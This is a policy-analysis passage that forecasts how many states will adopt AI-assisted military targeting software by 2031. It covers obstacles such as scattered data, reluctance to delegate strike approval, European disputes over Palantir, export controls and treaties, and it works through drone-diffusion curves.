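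The general aims to identify 3,000 targets a day, but identifying targets is easier than striking them. At that rate, a force would list 114,000 targets in 38 days. The United States struck about a ninth as many and ran down its Tomahawk stocks. NATO also starts from a low base, since JAPCC doubts that the alliance can handle even hundreds of targets a day. JAPCC's remedy, full digitisation with AI, is meant to raise capacity more than tenfold without more staff, but nobody has yet demonstrated this.

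European armies have so far responded more to the use of drones in recent wars than to reports of targeting software. *Lessons That Transfer* (2026), from the Hague think tank HCSS, finds that NATO's European members are adapting slowly to the war in Ukraine. One of its examples is a Dutch plan to recruit 1,000 to 1,200 people for drone and counter-drone units, which an army can add without changing who approves strikes.

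Recent wars have also given politicians a reason to be wary of fast targeting. A British defence official told Tollast and colleagues that social media now shows the results of a strike instantly, which leads people to demand answers from ministers. A minister who has seen Minab on the news may want to approve more strikes personally, just as generals ask for permission to delegate them. Some serving practitioners instead questioned whether rigorous legal checks are needed at all, arguing that the enemy ignores them. Two armies could therefore watch the same campaign and change their targeting doctrine in opposite directions.

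Defenders have been learning too, mostly about deception. In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of American rocket launchers, and Ukrainian officials said that Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at them. An army can just as easily broadcast false radio and radar emissions while its real units stay quiet and spread out. Because of these decoys, and because direction-finding is less accurate at long range, the attacker needs a drone or satellite to check each suspected target, and those are in short supply. Each decoy that software adds to the target list uses up drone or satellite time, or a missile.

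Decoys often misled computer-assisted targeting as early as the Vietnam War, when the US project Igloo White fed data from sensors along North Vietnamese supply routes into a central computer that helped direct air strikes. On the first day of the 2026 war, Iran's security council threatened to punish anyone who passed targeting information to the enemy. The Australian Institute of International Affairs article predicts that states that fear AI-assisted targeting will want more decoys, mobile launchers and communication sites. A poor state with a strong neighbour may do better to buy wooden decoy launchers than a targeting platform.

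## What slows adoption

A state that wants AI-assisted targeting may fail to get it, get it late, or get it from a different supplier. Most known obstacles cause a delay or a change of supplier. A delay lowers the number of adopters in a given year, and an obstacle that stops adoption lowers it permanently. A refusal that sends a buyer to another seller leaves the number unchanged, though it may alter the doctrine that comes with the software. Obstacles also affect different measures of adoption, so an army that buys a platform easily may still spend years learning to use it.

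### Data and staff

CSET's *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) finds that access to data is the main obstacle to adoption. It studies two US military tasks other than finding targets: supplying artillery units with ammunition and planning each day's air sorties. Neither needs a new kind of software, because parcel companies already solve mathematically the same problem when they match deliveries to vehicles and drivers in near real time. But parcel companies have current records of their trucks, stock and workers, and the US military lacks the equivalent.

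Suppose a target requires four cruise missiles of a type that only specially qualified pilots may fire. The software finds a squadron with two suitable jets and two free pilots. If the pilots' qualifications are recorded only in a file at the squadron, the software can't confirm that the mission is possible until somebody phones the squadron.

Orders from the top have not removed the obstacles to sharing data within the US military. A Pentagon review called for common data standards some twenty years ago, and the department has repeated the call since, most recently in a January 2026 memo from Defense Secretary Hegseth. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see real progress in sharing intelligence and the positions of American units, but little in sharing data on ammunition stocks or pilots' qualifications. The people who keep such data worry that others will misread it or find errors in it.

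This is narrow evidence for a forecast about other countries, because both case studies are American and concern systems that nobody has built yet. The United States has already made progress on data about the enemy, which is the data targeting needs most. A smaller army has fewer units to connect, which should help, but it also has fewer sensors. Commercial satellite images can fill part of that gap, as they did for Ukraine in 2022.

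Staff also need time. The XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022 the system was central to the corps's targeting. This took about two years even though the headquarters was well funded and had engineers sitting beside its soldiers. Installation alone took NATO fifteen months. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026) reports that Colonel Arnel David's project team at NATO has eight people and relies on staff officers to build their own applications. A buyer with less help than the corps had would probably take longer.

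Problems with data and staffing delay fielding by two years or more after a state gets the software. They do little to prevent the purchase, because a buyer may not discover how scattered its data is until the engineers arrive.

### Authority to approve strikes

Faster software helps only as far as the people who approve strikes can keep up. A minister who insists on approving every strike and spends 20 minutes on each can get through 30 in a ten-hour day. American forces averaged more than ten times that in Iran, about 340 targets a day, but only about 20 a day in Yemen in 2025. A government that expects only small campaigns can therefore buy a platform, use it to prepare target files, and leave approval in the capital.

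According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, a decision-support system has little chance of adoption unless it fits an army's existing procedures. Yet they add that speeding up a procedure rarely improves operations much unless the army also changes who decides and who checks. The fit that makes a system easy to accept therefore makes the old chain of approval likely to survive.

In Britain, too, Tollast and colleagues found that existing rules already allow delegation but ministers' habits hold it back. Changes in habits are harder to forecast than changes in rules, because no document records when a habit ends. The software could even strengthen these habits, since a minister who can open the same map as a corps commander no longer has to wait for a briefing and may ask to approve more strikes.

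Reluctance to delegate targeting decisions may slow the spread of doctrine, but it has not visibly stopped any government from buying the software. The closest measure of this reluctance is how long European governments took to arm their Reapers, more than five years in France and about nine in Italy, though politics explains only part of that delay. A fair guess for the delay in doctrine is around five years in peacetime. In a major war it could be months, since a government that kept every decision in the capital would lose targets faster than it could approve them.

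### Europe's dependence on Palantir

European governments argue much more about who should supply the software than about whether to use it. In June 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Derk Boswijk, told parliament that a "fully fledged alternative" to Palantir must be available within two years, as Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews. Some MPs had been pressing him. On 20 May, Dassen proposed in *Motie van het lid Dassen* (2026) that the government move to European alternatives. On 2 July, Dassen proposed a stricter motion to end all use of Palantir within two years, and noted that Dutch forces also use the company's software through NATO's Maven.

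Boswijk explained his policy in the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2026), a letter to parliament dated 29 June. It has two tracks. On one, the Netherlands develops a European decision-support system with partners, and he expects a basic version to work by the middle of 2028. Officials were talking to France, Germany, Norway and Britain about a joint plan. On the other track, Dutch forces keep using Palantir until the replacement is ready, under three safeguards:

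- Only Palantir employees with Dutch nationality and security clearance may enter the network.
- The data stays in a private cloud inside the Netherlands.
- Palantir's staff take no part in operations or exercises and see only metadata, such as usage statistics.

Two years is a short time to meet the defence target. In June the ministry was still working out the technical building blocks, assessing candidates and calculating the cost. Poland took three years to go from first tests to a contract for a finished product. In September another state secretary, Eric van der Burg, told parliament that it was not realistic to give concrete timetables for ending dependence on American technology (van der Burg, 2026, in *Beantwoording Kamervragen Palantir*). He was answering for the whole government, so the defence target still stood, but his answer suggests that ministers would accept a delay.

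Dutch forces have meanwhile kept the software. Boswijk told MPs that they had used Palantir since 2010 on a "very limited, compartmentalised, and small scale", and four weeks later he called its continued use crucial. These statements are compatible if a few people do important work with it. In his letter, he treats the existing installations as AI decision support but does not say whether staff use them for targeting. If they do, the Netherlands already has access to a national system and has kept that access despite the dispute.

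France is furthest ahead with a replacement. Its system, Arcadia, comes from Mistral AI, Safran, Thales and Airbus, and the army tested it at a NATO exercise in Poland from 8 to 26 June 2026, Euronews (2026) reported. Defence24 adds that French forces had already tried it in two exercises, Dacian Fall in Romania and Orion 26 in France. General Patrick Justel, the army's deputy chief of staff, described the choice as one between "adopt[ing] Maven blindly" and looking for other solutions. The NATO exercise exists mainly to check that allies' systems can exchange data, so taking part is weak evidence of how well Arcadia finds targets. Still, the three exercises put France at about the same stage as Britain, with a national system in trials.

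Germany is pursuing several options. Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, head of the German military's cyber command, confirmed on 28 April that it would not use Palantir for cloud services or military AI, according to The Wald Brief's *Can Europe Escape Palantir?*. President Macron and Chancellor Merz then agreed to examine a "European sovereign digital backbone", starting with Arcadia and unnamed German products (The Next Web's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*). Germany has also signed a letter of intent for Ukraine's DELTA, and it keeps access to Maven through NATO.

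Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads the NATO command responsible for modernising the alliance's forces, gave the main reply to these plans. The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir’s War AI, NATO Says* reports that he told Politico Europe has no viable alternative to Palantir's battlefield AI. He speaks for an alliance that has already bought the product, but as a French officer he has no national reason to prefer an American firm. His remark is compatible with the Dutch plan, since he was describing the present and Boswijk was aiming at 2028.

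Both sides appeal to interoperability, the ability of allied forces to work together. Dassen argued in May that European militaries would cooperate better on shared European systems. Van der Burg gave cooperation within NATO as a reason to keep Palantir for now. Colonel David answers that Maven is open enough for everyone. Companies from France, Germany, Finland and Britain have connected products to it, and a NATO innovation programme chose ten more prototypes from 425 applications. This openness may satisfy governments that want business for their own firms, but each European product built on Maven also makes the platform harder to replace.

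Concern about depending on a foreign supplier leads some states to build their own systems, which slows adoption somewhat. France, Germany and the Netherlands will probably field national systems two to four years later than they would have fielded Maven had they bought it at once, but their officers can use NATO's copy in the meantime. A forecaster who counted only Maven contracts would record these countries as holdouts, even though they are building the same kind of tool.

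### Companies that refuse

Google was Project Maven's initial contractor and left in 2018 after its employees protested. The programme carried on with other firms, and the XVIII Airborne Corps was testing the Maven platform by August 2020. Google's exit therefore delayed the Pentagon by at most about two years, and probably much less, since several companies were already involved.

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, wanted assurances from the Pentagon that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government would accept no restrictions and penalised the company by designating it a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear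 its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's security argument that Anthropic could influence its own models. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

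Neither of Anthropic's conditions would have blocked the kind of targeting that Maven supports, because Maven is not an autonomous weapon and searching for launchers abroad is not surveillance of Americans. If the company had won, American use of AI for decision support could have continued much as before.

The ruling may matter more to foreign buyers. If a maker's influence over its models is a security risk to the Pentagon, it is a greater risk to a country with no power over the maker, and the Dutch safeguards respond to that worry. A small state can't punish an American company for refusing, but it can choose a model whose files it can download and keep. Since NATO's version of Maven can switch between models, one model-maker's refusal should delay a user by months at most. Palantir's platform would be much harder to replace, but the company has shown no sign of withdrawing from an allied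 customer. A decision to cut off an ally would more likely come from Washington.

### Export rules

The United States can legally block exports of AI targeting systems. Its arms-export law, chiefly the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, covers military command-and-control systems, their software, and related training and technical help. A company generally needs government permission to supply any of these to a foreign army. Allies have had little trouble buying such systems, as the NATO and Polish purchases show.

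If Washington distrusts a state and refuses it a targeting platform, that could stop adoption for a time. The Missile Technology Control Regime's limits on drones and the American blacklisting of spyware firms mostly pushed buyers or sellers elsewhere, but a refused state would need another supplier, and no Chinese or Turkish targeting platform has a known foreign customer. The state could build its own from commercial mapping software and freely available AI models, which are harder to control than a finished military product, but many such states lack the programmers to do it.

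China's commerce ministry also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft applies when a company deploys a restricted model overseas, but not to customers who reach a model through a website or app. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. ChinaTalk reports in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

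The reported terms do not single out targeting software, but they would affect it because they treat installing a model differently from giving remote access to it. An army that keeps its targeting data on a closed network has to install the model there, and a Chinese supplier would need Beijing's approval to install a restricted one. A shop could use the same model online without that approval. The draft would therefore give the government a say over the first exports of a Chinese targeting platform. The ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one of its aims is to prevent misuse. China has sold armed drones to many governments that fight insurgents at home, so Beijing is more likely to use licences to choose its customers than to refuse them all. An army could also avoid the approval requirement by downloading an open Chinese model, which the draft does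 not restrict.

### Law and diplomacy

Governments have agreed several texts on military AI since 2023, but those that cover decision support are not binding. The one text that might become binding appears to leave decision support out.

| Text | Latest outcome | Binding? | Covers decision support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy | Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by October 2024 | No | Yes |
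| REAIM summit declarations | 35 of 85 states present endorsed the February 2026 text | No | Yes |
| UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 | Adopted in December 2024 | No | Yes |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, mandate on autonomous weapons | Experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 | Undecided | Apparently not |

The Political Declaration, an American initiative, applies to military AI in general. One provision asks states to train the people who use or approve AI systems to understand the systems' limits and resist automation bias. This training could add a few weeks to an officer's preparation, but the provision gives no state a reason to avoid the software.

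REAIM is a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. Support for its declarations has fallen. Around 60 states endorsed the one at the Seoul summit in 2024, but Reuters reported that only 35, not including the United States or China, endorsed the one at A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The UN resolution, which the same two governments proposed, covers decision support because it focuses specifically on uses of military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons, but it only asks for states' views.

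The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, and its 128 member states decide by consensus. At its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a clear majority at first backed negotiations on a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, to finish by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was then weakened. On Friday the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term nobody at the talks seemed able to explain. At about two on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to those words, and by half past three "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed. Løvold favours a treaty and writes as a critic, but Jurist's *UN arms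 conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports the same result. Governments will decide whether the new text binds them only after experts have spent two years drafting it.

Even a strong mandate would not have covered most targeting software. The UN guidance that Jurist cites uses the usual definition of autonomous weapons, which excludes systems like Maven. The convention could still cover decision support if the final text set a demanding test of human control, such as whether soldiers have enough time and information to refuse a target. An army whose soldiers approve targets with a tap might fail that test. The experts' 2025 draft already called for measures against automation bias. Without a demanding test of human control, a ban on autonomous weapons would probably speed up the adoption of decision support as the lawful alternative.

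Time also limits what the convention can do by 2031. Its most recent protocol, on unexploded munitions left after wars, was adopted in 2003 and took effect three years later. At that pace, a protocol adopted at the end of 2028 would take effect in late 2031 and bind only the states that had accepted it.

### Trust and public opinion

Soldiers who distrust software may ignore it after their ministry has paid for it. Algorithm aversion is the habit of rejecting a machine's good advice, the opposite error to automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested both with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

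Participants saw a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds and judged from its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right and whether participants were told its source was well tested or still in testing.

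In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. These shares include rounds in which the AI was right and so could not mislead anyone. Counting only rounds with wrong advice and adjusting for background, Kahn and colleagues estimated shares of about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the source was well tested and 4.6 percent when it was not, while the young members of the public barely distinguished between the two.

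The result on algorithm aversion looks more worrying for adoption, but it is less reliable. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so the expected totals are about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice for the public and 524 for the cadets. The analysis contains 1,592 and 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. People who kept a correct answer in those rounds would count as having rejected the advice, which means the true rate of distrust is probably lower.

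The cadets were volunteers who had not yet served as officers, and naming an aircraft is much simpler than judging a target file. Still, the response to testing suggests that staff would use software more if their military tested it and told them the results. Distrust therefore seems to delay adoption by months, and training can shorten that delay.

Voters are also less hostile to military AI than the campaign against "killer robots" might suggest. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

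Of the six military uses of AI that people rated, three were lethal. Identifying potential targets for future air strikes received the most support of these three, ahead of suggesting attack options in combat and well ahead of a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system had the lowest rating in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint only in Britain, at 3.89. (The researchers give the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, but on their scale of 1 to 7 it is 4.) Moral opposition to autonomous weapons predicted lower support for the fully autonomous system but hardly predicted people's views of military AI as a whole. People who thought AI was good for society were much more supportive. More surprisingly, people who saw AI as risky were also somewhat more supportive. They may think their country needs whatever its rivals are building.

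These results are limited as a forecast because respondents answered a month before the war on Iran and the strike on the school in Minab, and the question about air strikes did not mention mistakes. The survey also left out Ukraine, Israel, Russia, Turkey, India, Japan and South Korea, several of which are likely early adopters. It supports only the conclusion that European and American voters had no settled objection to AI-assisted targeting that politicians would have to obey. A scandal could still create one, and governments would then most likely tighten approval rules, since they can do that without giving up the software.

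### Ranking the obstacles

The list below ranks the obstacles by how long each probably delays a typical state that wants the technology. The figures are estimates based on the cases above.

| Rank | Obstacle | Mark it affects most | Effect | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reluctance to delegate approval | Doctrine | Delays | About five years in peace, months in a major war |
| 2 | Scattered data and untrained staff | Fielding | Delays | Two years or more after purchase |
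| 3 | Fear of depending on a foreign supplier | Access to a national system | Redirects, with some delay | Two to four years in parts of Europe |
| 4 | Export rules | Access | Redirects, or stops where no substitute exists | Months for allies; possibly years for others |
| 5 | Refusal by a company | Access | Redirects | Months, and at most about two years |
| 6 | Distrust among users and voters | Fielding | Delays | Months |
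| 7 | Treaties and declarations | Doctrine | Little so far | Probably none before 2031 |

The ranking of the top two obstacles, approval authority and data integration, depends on whether a country is at peace. A government under attack can let captains approve targets within a week, but connecting its radars, drones and intelligence files takes longer. For Poland or Taiwan, which are preparing for a large war, data integration may be the main obstacle.

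The data problem and ministers' reluctance to share the power to approve strikes may be the same obstacle. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the data problem as mainly bureaucratic, with units guarding information they have collected. Both the units and the ministers are protecting their control, and a leader strong enough to overrule one could probably overrule the other. If so, a forecast that adds the two delays together would count the same resistance twice.

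Export rules could be the biggest obstacle to adoption. Nearly all the evidence comes from the United States and its European allies, who can buy Maven. Most states are outside that group, and their first obstacle is finding a willing seller, before any problem with data or delegation. The drone market looked similar until China and then Turkey entered it, and export rules would become less important just as quickly if either began selling a targeting platform.

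## A forecast to 2031, worked through

Before adding the delays in that ranking, the forecaster needs to estimate how fast adoption would go without them. Reference-class forecasting does this by picking past cases that resemble the new one, measuring how fast they grew, applying that growth to today's count, adjusting for known differences, and stating a range as wide as past errors justify. The method keeps a vivid recent event, such as the Iran war, from setting the starting estimate. Its weak point is the choice of past cases. This forecast mainly uses armed MALE drones, with surveillance platforms as a check.

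The drone counts come from Drone Wars UK and its predecessors. All the projections are estimates based on the arithmetic and judgements below, not on any published forecast.

### Fitting a curve to drones

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped path, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining candidates run out. The logistic curve describes that path:

N(t) = M / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

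- N(t) is the number of adopters in year t.
- M is the ceiling, the number that will ever adopt.
- k is the growth rate. While adopters are few, their number grows by a fraction of roughly k each year.
- t0 is the year in which half of M have adopted and growth is fastest.
- e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718.

Rearranging the formula gives a straight line, ln(N / (M − N)) = k(t − t0), where ln is the natural logarithm. Two counts and a chosen ceiling, M, are enough to find k. With a ceiling of 120 states, the left side is ln(10/110), or −2.398, at the end of 2015, when the count was 10 states. In November 2026, with 54 states, it is ln(54/66), or −0.201. Dividing the difference of 2.197 by 11 years gives a k of 0.200 a year. The line crosses zero at t0, which falls in 2027. For the end of 2031, the formula gives 120 / (1 + e^(−0.8)), or 83 states.

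The same steps for three ceilings give these results.

| Ceiling M | k per year | t0 | Curve's value for 2008 (actual: 3) | New states per year now | End of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.243 | 2023 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 70 |
| 120 | 0.200 | 2027 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 83 |
| 190 | 0.179 | 2031 | 3.0 | 6.9 | 94 |

The projections for 2031 differ by 24 states, although the ceilings differ by 110. Over a longer period, the choice of ceiling matters most. By 2040, the lowest curve reaches 79 states and the highest reaches 158.

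Three counts are too few to estimate the ceiling reliably. A curve through all three needs a ceiling of about 200, which is more than the 193 members of the United Nations. The early counts fit a high ceiling better, while the recent pace of about four new states a year fits a ceiling of 80 better. Longer records have a similar problem. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, a study of such curves in marketing, found that the estimated ceiling is often close to the latest count simply because the data stop there. In simulations of typical marketing cases, the estimated ceiling was up to 20 percent too low, and the study describes long-term forecasts from these models as problematic.

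The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Unarmed and Dangerous* (2020) counted 95 countries with military drones of any kind in service. Those countries are the most likely buyers of armed drones, so 80 or 120 is somewhat more believable than 190.

### The Bass model and the problem of starting from zero

A logistic curve has only one engine, imitation, because its growth depends on how many have already adopted. The Bass model, which marketing researchers use for new products, adds a second:

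new adopters per year = (p + q × N/M) × (M − N)

q measures imitation, and p measures outside influence, which would lead to adoption even if nobody else had adopted. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a textbook chapter, notes that the Bass model becomes the logistic curve when p is zero. For targeting software, outside influence would include a supplier's sales visit or a threat on the border. Imitation would include a Polish officer wanting the system that NATO colleagues use.

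The choice between a logistic curve and a Bass model matters for doctrine because there are no confirmed adopters yet. A logistic curve that starts at zero stays at zero. In a Bass model with a ceiling of 80 adopters and a p of 0.01, where p is the yearly rate of adoption without copying others, the expected number of adopters in the first year is 0.8. But there are no data for estimating p for targeting doctrine, so a Bass forecast would still be a guess.

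Neither model has a term for a new seller. That is a serious omission, since Horowitz and colleagues attribute the change in who obtained armed drones after 2011 to China's entry into the market as a supplier.

### How the method would have done before

We can test this method on the drone record. A forecaster who fitted the curve at the start of 2021, using the 10 states of 2015 and the 20 known by then, would have predicted 38 to 43 states for the end of 2026, depending on which of the three ceilings they used. The actual number is 54, so the forecast would have been 20 to 30 percent too low, because Turkish exports were about to grow rapidly.

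Suppose the forecaster had waited until the end of 2023, when there were 43 states, and fitted the curve to the three boom years. The projection for the end of 2026 would have been 64 to 80, or 19 to 48 percent too high. The same method missed in both directions within three years. Each time, the true number fell outside the whole range produced by varying the ceiling, so that range did not show how large the error could be.

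Counting states that already had armed drones or were trying to get them gave a better forecast over a short period. In March 2020 the Center for the Study of the Drone listed 12 countries that it could confirm as operators of armed drones, plus 22 that were acquiring or developing them or had operated them in the past. Drone Wars UK counted 34 operators three years later, the same as the 2020 total, but the match is partly luck because the two groups used different rules. By November 2026 there were 54 operators. The method omits states that decide to buy later, so its forecasts are good for two or three years and too low after that.

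The starting count is uncertain. *Unmanned Ambitions*, a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, put the number of states with armed drones at 24, while a stricter American count put it at 12. A forecaster who started from the American count and checked the result against PAX's would see a doubling that came only from the difference in counting.

Experts who forecast without a curve did no better. *Every Country Will Have Armed Drones Within 10 Years* (Tucker, 2014) quoted the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who expected drones to be "everywhere really quickly" once countries like China began to export them. Sharkey was right about the cause but badly overestimated the pace. Mary Cummings, a Duke University professor and former Navy pilot, agreed that most countries could have armed drones within ten years but thought it premature to say that they would, given the cost and the ground equipment.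 She was right, and the same distinction between what countries could do and what they will do applies to software.

Analysts at the RAND Corporation made a safer forecast in 2018. According to the Center for Public Integrity (2018), they wrote that around ten countries had used the most capable drones and that the number was about to grow. It did grow, but their forecast was almost impossible to get wrong because it didn't say by how much or by when. The Gillis' 2016 prediction erred in the opposite direction to Sharkey's.

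Forecasts of AI progress have more often been too low than too high. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on AI tests. They expected the best model to solve about 13 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems by the middle of 2022, but it solved about 50 percent. This is a reason to expect targeting software to be much better in 2031 than its buyers now imagine, but a weaker reason to expect more armies to use it, because the main obstacles to adoption are scattered data and officers' reluctance to give up authority. Better models might help with the data, for example by reading a squadron's spreadsheets even when they have no common format. They can also write software, which would make a home-built platform cheaper for a state that no supplier will serve.

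### From three states to thirteen

The forecast uses the four marks of adoption and the same standards of evidence as the nineteen-state count, but applies them to the whole world. A state counts as an adopter once there is enough public evidence to show adoption, which may be years after it adopted, so the starting totals are minimums.

The fielding forecast starts with three states: the United States, Israel and Ukraine. With the drone growth rates, the curves give four or five states at the end of 2028 and seven to nine at the end of 2031.

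Combat use needs a different rate, because many owners of armed drones have never fired them. The number of states that had carried out drone strikes rose from three in 2008 to 22 in 2026, or about 12 percent a year. At that rate, a count of three states would grow to about four by the end of 2028 and five by the end of 2031.

The only way to start a curve for doctrine is to count the partial American entry as a full one. Applying the drone rates then gives two or three states with changed doctrine by 2031. This estimate is barely more than a placeholder, but it is consistent with the delay in arming European Reapers. If doctrine follows fielding by about five years in peacetime, the states that could have changed their doctrine by 2031 are mostly those that field the software today.

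The next table adjusts the results for 2031. Each adjustment is a judgement about how many states a factor adds or removes.

| Step, end of 2031 | Fielding | Combat use | Doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result from past growth | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Alliance-wide purchase | +3 | 0 | +1 |
| Software delivery | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wartime demand | +3 | +2 | +2 |
| Scattered data and untrained staff | −2 | −1 | −1 |
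| Reluctance to delegate | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Supplier disputes | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Adjusted estimate | 13 | 6 | 3 |

NATO's purchase increases fielding most directly, because officers encounter the system in allied headquarters and then ask for it at home. More of those headquarters are getting it. The alliance's command in Norfolk, Virginia, was due to begin integrating Maven in April or May 2026 (Rozouvan, 2026, *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System by end of May*). Poland's insistence on compatibility shows how access through NATO can lead to a national contract.

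Software delivery adds two states to the forecast because a supplier can license any number of copies, whereas Baykar has to build every drone. The increase is small because installation still takes engineers with security clearances, who are scarce.

The forecast adds three states to the fielding count to allow for wartime demand. This covers states that feel threatened now, such as Taiwan and Poland's neighbours, and the chance that better evidence will emerge about armies already at war. It does not allow for a new war between major powers.

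However, a state that buys a system in 2030 will probably still be connecting its data at the end of 2031, which removes about two states from the count. The deductions for doctrine may count the same resistance twice. If they do, correcting for it would raise the doctrine estimate to four.

Supplier disputes have become more common, but they reduce the forecast by only one because most governments that object to Palantir still want similar software. Brommersma and Cadwalladr (2026), in *'A new kind of power'*, report that Denmark dropped a major purchase of Palantir technology after President Trump's threats against Greenland, even though talks were well advanced. The Swiss military repeatedly rejected the company's software on national security grounds, and Spain is declining to renew its only contract. Grasso (2026), in *Armies, healthcare systems and intelligence services*, reports that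 Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told shareholders in August that "the growth sucks" in Europe, but also that at least 11 European governments had contracts with the company, some of them for health care or customs.

Access to a national system does not need the same adjustments, because a state can sign a contract before it solves its problems with data and staff. The two reference classes give very different forecasts. The drone curve, with a ceiling of 120, takes today's four states to ten by the end of 2031. Surveillance platforms spread much faster. If one country had such a platform in 2008 and 80 had one in 2019, as Greitens counted, k is about 0.45, and four states become 32. That is probably too high, since she listed a country if even one of its cities had a platform. Poland, France and the Netherlands each need only a delivery, a decision or a clarification to count, so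 the estimate is about 20.

| Mark | December 2026 | End of 2028 | End of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a national system | 4 | 11 (8–16) | 20 (12–32) |
| Fielding | 3 | 7 (5–10) | 13 (8–20) |
| Combat use | 3 | 4 (3–6) | 6 (4–10) |
| Doctrine | 0, plus 1 partial | 1 (0–3) | 3 (1–7) |

Each range is meant to contain the true result four times in five. The ranges are wide because the tests on drones were off by up to half. The first row leaves out access through NATO.

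### Who the adopters would be

The drone record suggests that the queue is the better guide to 2028. NATO's queue is the easiest to see. Below is the probability that each of its 32 members will have fielded a targeting system in its own headquarters.

| NATO member | By end of 2028 | By end of 2031 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100% | 100% | Already fielded |
| Britain | 60% | 90% | Trials since 2025; full web promised for 2027 |
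| France | 40% | 80% | Arcadia tried in three exercises |
| Poland | 40% | 80% | Contract signed |
| Netherlands | 30% | 60% | Existing Palantir software; replacement due in 2028 |
| Turkey | 30% | 50% | Strong arms industry, but no known platform |
| Germany | 15% | 50% | Several options, none chosen |
| Each of the other 25 | 1% | 6% | Access through NATO only |

The probabilities sum to an expected 3.4 adopters at the end of 2028 and 6.6 at the end of 2031. Poland's odds reflect how long installation and learning take. NATO needed 15 months from contract to full installation, which for Poland would mean February 2028. The American corps that first used Maven took about two years to make it central to its work, and the same learning period would take Poland to early 2030. The Polish government has shown that it intends to use what it buys. *Poland signs major $300 million contract with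 Palantir over five years* (The News International, 2026) reports that the deal accompanies a separate $5.5 billion Polish programme for AI, cyber and electronic warfare.

There is too little evidence outside NATO to estimate probabilities for individual countries, so the next table gives a central estimate and a range for each group of states. Each state belongs to only one group. States that would need the supplier's staff to run the software are in the low-capacity row, whoever the supplier is. The table also has a row for states that build their own systems, so the totals are complete.

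| Group | Fielding, end of 2028 | Fielding, end of 2031 | Combat use, end of 2031 | Doctrine, end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO members | 3 (2–5) | 7 (4–10) | 2 (1–4) | 2 (0–5) |
| US partners in Asia and the Gulf | 1 (0–2) | 2 (0–5) | 0 (0–2) | 0 (0–1) |
| Buyers from China | 0 (0–1) | 0 (0–2) | 0 (0–1) | 0 |
| Buyers from Turkey and Israel | 0 (0–1) | 1 (0–3) | 1 (0–2) | 0 |
| Low-capacity states | 0 | 0 (0–1) | 0 (0–1) | 0 |
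| Israel, Ukraine, Russia, China and India | 3 (2–4) | 3 (2–5) | 3 (2–4) | 1 (0–3) |
| Total | 7 | 13 | 6 | 3 |

The totals match the adjusted estimates, which is only mild reassurance, because the same reading of the evidence produced both.

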